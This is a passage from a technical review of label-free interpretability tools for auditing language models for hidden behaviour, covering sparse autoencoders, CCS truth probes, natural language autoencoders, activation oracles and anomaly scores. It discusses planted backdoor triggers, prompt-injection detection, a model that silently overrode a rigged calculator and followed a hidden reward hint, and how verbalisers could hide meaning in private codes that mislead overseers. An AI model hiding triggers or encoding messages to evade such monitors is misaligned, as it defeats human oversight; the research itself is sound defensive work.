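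The safety case study used a public Anthropic dataset in which human raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that were stronger in the rejected answers. Some were clearly relevant, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", seemed irrelevant but helped them find a flaw in the data. Rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, because raters choosing between a harmful answer and a useless one preferred the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. A model trained on these choices might learn to be brief instead of safe. With a Matryoshka SAE, they found mostly unrelated features, such as one for bicycle components.

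This is a real discovery, but the search used the raters' choices as labels to pick out features, even though the features themselves were learned without labels. Anyone who thought to compare lengths could also have found the pattern easily. Because the flaw was in a dataset, the study doesn't show that a Temporal SAE can find behaviour hidden in a model.

For the rare trigger state from the earlier example, the result depends on how long the state lasts. If it lasts one token, that token is paired with the one before it and the one after it, neither of which has the state. A high-level feature for the state would make both pairs less similar and no pair more similar, so the contrastive term discourages it. If the two codes in a pair were otherwise identical and the new feature were as strong as the rest of the code combined, their similarity would fall from 1 to 0.71. A low-level feature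 could still represent the state, but this is as unlikely as in an ordinary SAE.

If the state lasts through a response of 500 tokens, 499 pairs have both tokens in the state and only 2 have just one. Few other tokens in the batch will be in the same state, so a feature for it also helps to pick out the true partner. Contrastive training therefore favours keeping the state, but it may still not learn a feature for it, because the state is on for only 1 token in 100,000 and features for the topic may already identify most partners.

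### Learning a timescale for each feature

The 20% share for high-level features is a guess, and real features don't divide neatly into lasting and fleeting. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the contrastive loss and let reconstruction determine how long each feature lasts. Their encoder computes a sparse strength aₜ for each feature at token t, as usual, but the decoder reads a running average of it:

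hₜ = λ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) aₜ

Here hₜ is the feature's state, not an activation of the target model. Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 0.999, and training raises it if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct later activations. This adds only one learned parameter per feature.

Most features decayed quickly. The median λ on Pythia 160M was about 0.13, so the median feature kept about 13% of its state after one token. The median was higher in larger models and reached 0.34 in Pythia 12B. On Gemma, the Persistent SAE reconstructed activations as well as a standard SAE, with an FVE of 0.73 for both, while a Temporal SAE reached 0.70. However, the Persistent SAE's decoder could use more features, because around 560 had a nonzero state at any token. When restricted to the 20 largest, the Persistent SAE scored 0.69 and the standard SAE 0.72.

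The same experiments cast some doubt on the fixed split. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik measured how long the signal along each feature's direction stayed elevated after the feature had been active. The signal lasted longer for features with a higher λ, but the high-level and low-level groups of a Temporal SAE were not clearly separated. On Pythia, the high-level features of their Temporal SAE changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, scoring 0.18 and 0.11 on a measure where lower is smoother. Bhalla and colleagues had found the reverse, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17. On Gemma, both papers found that the high-level features were smoother. Because the results on Pythia conflict, an auditor should check how the features in each group behave instead of relying on the group names.

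An auditor can also use the λ values to select features without labels. In text spliced together from several exam subjects, a classifier using only the slowest 1% of features on Gemma identified the current subject with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%. A classifier using all the features of a standard SAE, averaged over time with λ fixed at 0.9, did better, with an AUC of 0.91. But this averaging ruins reconstruction, and the information about the subject is spread over the whole dictionary. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating that information in a few features that an auditor could read.

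A more safety-related test was detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The researchers ran transcripts of such agents through Gemma and trained a linear probe at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't rely on a visibly malicious action. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

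Memory alone probably doesn't explain this. The highest λ among the example features published for Gemma is about 0.92, and a feature with that λ loses half its state after 8 tokens and practically all of it after 350. It can carry the signal that far only by becoming active again, which is possible because the model's later activations still reflect the injection. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik suggest that both mechanisms contribute. Their probe also needed labels, so the test shows that the slow features retain the information, but not that an auditor would have noticed it without them.

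At the same λ of 0.92, only 8% of a one-token trigger would enter the state, while a state that stays on reaches 90% of its full strength after 27 tokens. A fast feature with a λ of 0.13 passes on 87% of a one-token trigger immediately. Unlike the contrastive term, this design doesn't penalise brief states, but it doesn't make rare ones easier to learn.

### Searching for truth with negations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed an earlier contrastive method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a single feature in a model's activations, whether the model represents a statement as true. If auditors could read this feature, they could detect lies without knowing the right answers. CCS turns each question into a pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", of which exactly one is true.

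CCS records an activation for each half and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from the "Yes" half, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly. The second term, the confidence term, prevents this collapse by penalising uncertain outputs, and so plays the same role as negatives in InfoNCE. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

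CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the evaluation counted whichever assignment scored better, which required a small use of labels.

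### Whatever is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth, although the argument for CCS was that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain an even number of words, let v be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = v and p⁻ = 1 − v is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that it would learn one in practice.

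They then showed experimentally that CCS probes can learn distracting features instead of the intended one. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many probes instead identified the added word perfectly, and two simpler methods, PCA and clustering, also detected the word instead of the sentiment. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

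In a third experiment, Alice stated no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies and the right answers about everything else. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering still mostly gave the right answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to remove crude distractions such as "Banana" but not the characters' beliefs, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs is as consistent under negation as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the halves, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

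Later methods that elicit answers from a model without labels have the same limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a range of methods on data where another feature was more prominent than truth, and none was reliable.

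A hidden behaviour, especially a rare one, is unlikely to be the most prominent feature of the data, although an auditor with no particular concept in mind may be happy to find whatever is most prominent.

### When a dataset fails to isolate one feature

To explain why CCS behaves this way, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on Amazon reviews stayed at about 94% without the consistency term, but fell from 93% to 67% without the confidence term. Other safeguards against the useless answer of 0.5 didn't restore the accuracy, so the confidence term was evidently also pulling the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

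That pull is useful because a direction with hardly any variation is consistent for a trivial reason. Both halves of every pair lie near zero, so their probabilities are near 0.5 and add up to 1. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a good direction should be consistent relative to how much the activations vary along it. For a direction of length 1, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the positions of the two halves of pair i along it. They compare the variation of the sums with that of the separate halves:

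Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σᵢ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2 Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

This measure is most negative when the halves of a pair lie far from the centre on opposite sides. A pair at 3 and −3 contributes −18, a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.02, and a pair with both halves at 3 contributes +18. Finding the best direction is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. The solution yields a list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. The measure still favours large variation, but a second version that uses ratios instead of differences gave similar accuracy.

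If the pairs differ in only one way, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. CCS was unreliable on datasets where the eigenvalues were closer in size. On SNLI, for example, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts.

COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, had two prominent eigenvalues. The first direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, as the researchers found by reading the examples at its extremes. The model represented the answers less prominently than sentiment, in the second direction, which predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The best of the 30 CCS probes reached 68%, and the median was 55%.

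An auditor can compute the eigenvalues without labels and learn from them that a dataset mixes several features, but can't tell from them which feature is truth. On COPA, identifying the first direction required reading the examples, and identifying the second required the right answers. For open-ended discovery, a list of directions may be more useful than a single probe, because each strong direction is a candidate feature that the auditor can examine.

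However, the list covers only features that differ between the halves of a pair. If a question sets off the trigger from the running example, the same fixed vector is added to both halves. Both move to the same side, which lowers that direction's rank. To bring it to the top of the list, the auditor would need pairs in which only one half sets off the trigger, and they can't write those without knowing the trigger.

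## Autoencoders that pass activations through text

An auditor who finds a strong direction or an unfamiliar feature still has to work out what it represents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoids that step by encoding activations as ordinary English. Training rewards a description if another language model can rebuild the activation from it.

### From an activation to text and back

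Both models start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the activation, rescaled, in that token's place. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads z and outputs a vector R(z). With every activation h scaled to length 1, the loss is

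loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

A plain copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer activation as an input, and it responds with nonsense. Training therefore has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises each one. The verbaliser learns to write the summary when given the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
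2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes its own descriptions of new activations, and both models learn from the reconstruction error. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the second stage, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because its output is discrete words and the error has no gradient with respect to them. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to lower error more likely. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the fourth becomes more likely and the first less likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes training NLAs for Qwen3-8B with 8 descriptions for each of 256 activations, repeated 500 times, or about a million descriptions. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training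 steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training.

Nothing in the loss requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also subtract a penalty from the verbaliser's reward:

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL

KL measures how far the verbaliser's word probabilities have moved from a fixed starting version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The original version also rescales the error with a logarithm.)

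The verbaliser could also score well by copying the text the target model was reading. It can't copy everything, because the training passages are longer than the descriptions, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences. Even a short quotation can raise the score a lot. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description can therefore get a high FVE without containing any information about the model's reasoning.

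### How label-free the method is

No human labels any activations, but the warm start depends on another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt Claude to list the features a language model would use to predict the next token, focusing on what that model must be "thinking about". They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and brings unknown biases into the descriptions.

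Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much these guesses matter by corrupting them. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence took up space in a description of limited length and didn't help tell one activation from another.

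They then asked Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false, and used them to train a second NLA on Qwen2.5 7B. Another Claude model judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | Reconstructor's FVE on Claude's summaries | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
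| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning evidently removes what doesn't help reconstruction, but a false claim can help. If a verbaliser always describes exercise advice as a book about exercise, the reconstructor can learn that this description means exercise advice. The summaries were also partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so that paragraph may account for most of the score. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and larger NLAs make far more true claims. It still shows that the truth of the descriptions depends partly on the warm start, and that the FVE doesn't reveal when the warm start is bad.

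### Hidden codes and false claims

Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code in which the words don't have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but shortening also removes information, not just any code.

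In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that the FVE alone cannot rule out such a code. If the verbaliser swapped the words "recipe" and "poem" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be unchanged, but a human reader would be misled. Denamganaï therefore tried independent reconstructors, which hadn't trained with the verbaliser. For the Qwen2.5 7B NLA, an independent reconstructor did no worse than the original at matching descriptions to true accounts. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests a mild private convention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also compares reconstructors trained with the verbaliser to independent ones, to judge each claim in a description separately.

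False claims are a much bigger problem than codes. In the Claude NLAs, verifiably false claims about the text were common from the start, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training. These claims were usually related to the subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. According to Zhang and Turner's summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

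Repetition is another sign of reliability. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred across tokens were more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. All these rules of thumb come from claims about the text, which can be checked against it. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

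The rate of false claims doesn't stay flat for every model. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of the claims were not supported by the source text. But a judge given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

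Writing quality also declined steadily in the Claude NLAs, as might be expected when the reward doesn't favor good prose. Informal experiments suggested that dropping the logarithm from the reward would help.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain are opposites. A reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, the same as it would get without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. The copy can show which of the two opposites is right, so the description earns a reward for excluding the vertical pair. On three models, Flow-NLA's descriptions became about as informative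 as those of ordinary NLAs, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects.

### Steering with an edited description

A description can match an activation without saying anything about what the model will do with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a causal link by editing descriptions. They returned to the couplet in which a Claude model plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. With z′ for the edited description, the difference Δ = R(z′) − R(z) gives a steering direction:

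h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At a high enough strength α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

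The edit inserted the word "mouse", so it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt, and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations at that token only. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction of similar strength. The edit contained no numbers, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice.

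However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't replicate on Anthropic's public service. A random direction is also a fairly weak comparison. Steering with the difference produced by an unrelated edit would better show whether the meaning of the change mattered.

### Tracing the Russian replies

An auditor can use descriptions that are unreliable in detail, as the case of an early Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the NLA's descriptions for names of languages in five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that named languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

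The mention of vodka in the Russian prompt probably wasn't the cue, because Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Such a strong inference from so little evidence made them suspect the faulty translations mentioned earlier, which they then found in the training data. The NLA suggested where to look, but the proof came from the data. Retraining the model without those examples would be a still stronger test.

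The researchers used the same approach when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each SAE feature influences the output, confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

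### Tests with known answers

Success stories like these don't show how often an NLA misses something or misleads. For that, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. The model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The activations therefore held information that the model didn't use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with the descriptions, so an auditor with a stronger model might learn more by having it read the transcript.

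Denamganaï used a harder test. For each of about 95 conversations per model tested, a language model wrote one true account and several fluent versions with one or two claims changed. A judge then ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. Scores are scaled so that a judge given shuffled descriptions gets 0% and a perfect judge gets 100%. The judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. Matching descriptions to their conversations was much easier. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that a description can identify an activation and still misdescribe it.

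An NLA is more useful to an auditor for revealing facts about the model's own processing than for describing what is already in the transcript. One such fact is whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which researchers can establish by running the model again without the hint. In Denamganaï's experiments, a linear probe recovered this information from the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, where scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds. They suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result suggests instead that the information is present and the verbaliser fails to report it, although it involved different models and a different task.

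More training doesn't reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen answer maths problems immediately and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method, much as Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. A plausible method also may not be the one the model used, because a verbaliser that has worked out the problem could guess the method.

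Mossing helped develop the original NLA, and several changes in the new paper address the critics' complaints. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, and the main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected. When the judge did this throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague instead. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one helped it find concepts that were clearest in early layers.

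In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had better results with models trained to keep a word secret. They gave the NLA the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and its descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

### Chalnev's version and activation oracles

Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also trains a verbaliser and a reconstructor by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the warm start. The main difference is the warm start. According to Lek and colleagues, Chalnev's verbaliser first learns to answer questions about activations and to predict the surrounding tokens, instead of imitating another model's summaries.

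An activation oracle, a related but supervised tool, is a finetuned copy of the target model that takes an activation and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and writes an answer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on questions with known answers, for example about a hidden system prompt, and on predicting the tokens around an activation. An oracle suits an auditor who already has a specific question, but the question can suggest an answer. If asked whether the model took its user for a Russian speaker, an oracle could answer "yes" without using the activation. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence. They also found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10%.

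*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* identifies another way for an oracle to appear to succeed, called text inversion. Because most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens, an oracle can recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it. On three tasks where this couldn't help, the released Qwen3 oracles performed at or near chance:

- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it
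- telling whether a chain of reasoning that never mentioned the user had changed its answer to please the user
- identifying what was missing from an unsolvable logic puzzle

The oracles did better at tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a direction added to the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, supplied activations from more layers and adjusted how they enter the oracle. The new oracles were easier to use but only marginally more capable.

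NLAs have the same problem, since describing the text is a good way to reconstruct an activation. An auditor can control for this by giving a language model the transcript without the activations and counting only what the NLA adds to that model's answers.

### Writing text that activates a direction

A description is hard to check because its judge, the reconstructor, is itself a trained model. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, replaced that judge with the target model. Their system, called a MAEM, takes a direction v and writes an example instead of a description. The target model then reads the example x, and the score is the best match at any of its tokens:

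s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

The warm start pairs activations with the text that came before them, and SAE directions with the corpus passages that activate them most. Neither the warm start nor the reinforcement learning that follows uses labels or another model's judgments. Anyone can check an example by running the target model on its text.

The researchers trained one MAEM on Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on steering directions for 334 known concepts. After reading eight MAEM examples, a judge picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time. The judge was right 92.8% of the time with NLA descriptions, which isn't a significant difference, and 61.4% of the time with the best matches from 10 million tokens of web text. NLAs did better on concepts that the model represented internally but hadn't written. For factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, eight NLA descriptions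 named that step 82% of the time, compared with 50% for eight MAEM examples.

They also planted 48 backdoors, each a small finetuning change with one direction that detects the trigger and another that writes the response. When the trigger was an ordinary topic such as Norway, 69% of the examples for the detecting direction mentioned it, counting whichever sign of the direction worked better. For three-digit code triggers, none mentioned the code. The writing direction was more informative. Words from the planted response appeared in 85% of its examples for topic triggers and 21% for code triggers.

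MAEM examples tend to resemble one another, so they can give too narrow an idea of a feature. Descriptions based on them covered only 38% of the passages that activate an SAE feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature at all.

A MAEM also needs a direction to start from. In the running example, an auditor who had somehow isolated the added vector could probably learn what it makes the model do, but not the secret code that triggers it. An NLA needs no direction, but the auditor has to apply it to a token where the state is on. If the state is on at 1 token in 100,000 and each description is 500 tokens long, the auditor would have to generate about 50 million tokens of descriptions on average to reach one.

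Bazzani and Mossing train NLAs to describe averages of up to 256 activations. This would cut the reading to about 200,000 tokens, but averaging dilutes the signal from a one-token trigger. Even at the right token, the description might not mention the trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger. The verbaliser starts as a copy of that model, so it may have the same limitation.

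## Scoring unusual activations within one model

Describing activations in words takes a lot of computation, so an auditor needs a quick way to choose which ones to describe. One way is an anomaly score, which requires only the target model and a set of trusted inputs on which the auditor believes the model behaves normally. The auditor records the activations on those inputs, fits a statistical description of them, and scores each later input by how far its activations depart from that description. Inputs that score above a threshold are flagged. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the trusted scores, 1% of harmless inputs will be flagged by mistake, provided they resemble the trusted ones.

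### Four kinds of score

One score is the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², of an autoencoder trained on trusted activations. The error should be higher for activations unlike those in its training data, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a flexible autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct unusual inputs well. In the running example, suppose the autoencoder has an FVE of 0.8. If it can't represent the trigger's vector at all, its error rises by a quarter, the same increase as for an equally accurate prediction from context. If it reconstructs 80% of the vector's squared length, as it does for everything else, its error rises by only a twentieth.

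The Mahalanobis distance needs no autoencoder. With μ for the mean of the trusted activations and Σ for their covariance matrix,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D measures distance in standard deviations, so a small shift in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary can count for more than a large shift where they vary a lot. Suppose activations follow a bell curve with the same variance in all 4,096 directions. D² then averages 4,096 on ordinary tokens, with a standard deviation of about 91. The trigger shifts activations by about 14.3 standard deviations, which adds the square of that, about 205, to D². This is only about 2.3 standard deviations of D², so a threshold that catches half of the triggered tokens also flags about 1% of ordinary ones.

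The result depends on the direction of the added vector. The trigger would add about 2,050 to D² and stand out clearly if the vector pointed in a direction with a tenth of the average variance, but it would add only about 20 and be hard to notice if the variance in that direction were ten times the average.

A third kind of score estimates p(h), the probability density of trusted activations at h, and flags low values. The Mahalanobis distance D is the special case where the density is a single Gaussian, so log p(h) is a constant minus D²/2. A normalising flow can fit more complicated distributions. This network reversibly maps activations to random noise with a known density, which lets us compute p(h) at any point.

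The fourth kind looks for features that are rare on trusted data. Johnston and colleagues simply counted the SAE features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted inputs. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine rarity with reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. At strength 1, a feature active on 1 example in 1,000 adds 6.9 to the score, and one active on half of them adds nothing. Unlike the other scores, this one can be traced to the features that raised it. But it will miss a trigger too rare to have its own feature, unless the trigger happens to activate other rare features.

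Spelling mistakes also make a model's activations look unusual. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on stories without typos, and found that putting a typo in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. Typos also activated many extra features in Llama 3.1 8B. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, had a similar effect. An auditor would want to flag the jailbreaks without also flagging every misspelt prompt.

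Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, treat rare features in almost the opposite way. They group the SAE codes of safe prompts into clusters and keep only the features that are active most often. A prompt's score is its distance to the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features alone. In five models of 8 to 26 billion parameters, this score separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.84 to 0.91, and a linear probe trained with labels reached 0.97 to 0.99. The new score did clearly better than Mahalanobis distance on GPT-oss 20B (0.90 against 0.84) and clearly worse on Gemma 4 26B (0.86 against 0.90). A trigger feature that never appears on safe prompts would not count towards this score.

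*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scores activations by direction alone. It finds the direction in which activations on safe prompts vary most and measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's last activation. Ignoring length makes massive activations matter less, but many very different activations lie at the same angle to any one direction and so get the same score.

Both methods look for harmful requests, which differ from safe ones in subject. A model can represent that difference while behaving exactly as its developers intended, so the results provide little evidence about hidden behaviour.

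### Why high density need not mean normal

In high dimensions, an activation can have a high probability density and still be unusual. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions has its highest density at the centre. Yet a random draw almost always has a length between 61 and 67, because its 4,096 squared deviations add up to about 4,096, or 64². The density at the centre is e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at a length of 64, but the region near the centre has so little volume that draws practically never land there. Statisticians call the thin shell that contains nearly all the draws the typical set.

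Mahalanobis distance and scores that flag only low density would both rate an activation at the exact centre as perfectly normal. A hidden behaviour that suppressed much of a model's ordinary variation could move activations towards the centre and make them look safer.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in image models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and tested whether low density could pick out pictures of house numbers. The AUC was 0.105, far below chance, so the flow usually gave the house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

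The typical set is one possible explanation. Another is that low-level detail dominates the density. Images with plain backgrounds are easy to predict pixel by pixel, so they score highly whatever they show. A third is that the estimated density contains errors. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and better training would help most with the third.

One remedy is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low:

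typicality score = |−log p(h) − average of −log p on trusted data|

This raised the AUC for house numbers to 0.79. But it scored 0.42 on pictures of celebrities, worse than the plain density's 0.50, because the densities of those pictures overlapped with those of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues instead run the flow backwards, from image to noise, and test whether the resulting numbers look like independent draws from a bell curve. This test reached 0.95 on house numbers and 0.67 on celebrities. It can also fail on normal data, since the flow didn't turn large plain backgrounds into proper noise.

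The problem also appears in language-model activations. Johnston and colleagues used the same normalising flow to score Llama 3.1 8B activations in two ways. Density gave an average AUC of 0.58, while Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs gave 0.74. On addition problems, the AUCs were 0.48 and 0.99. The flow had evidently preserved information that the density score failed to use, possibly because density depends on both where the flow maps an activation and how much it stretches the space around it, and the stretching may be unrelated to the anomaly.

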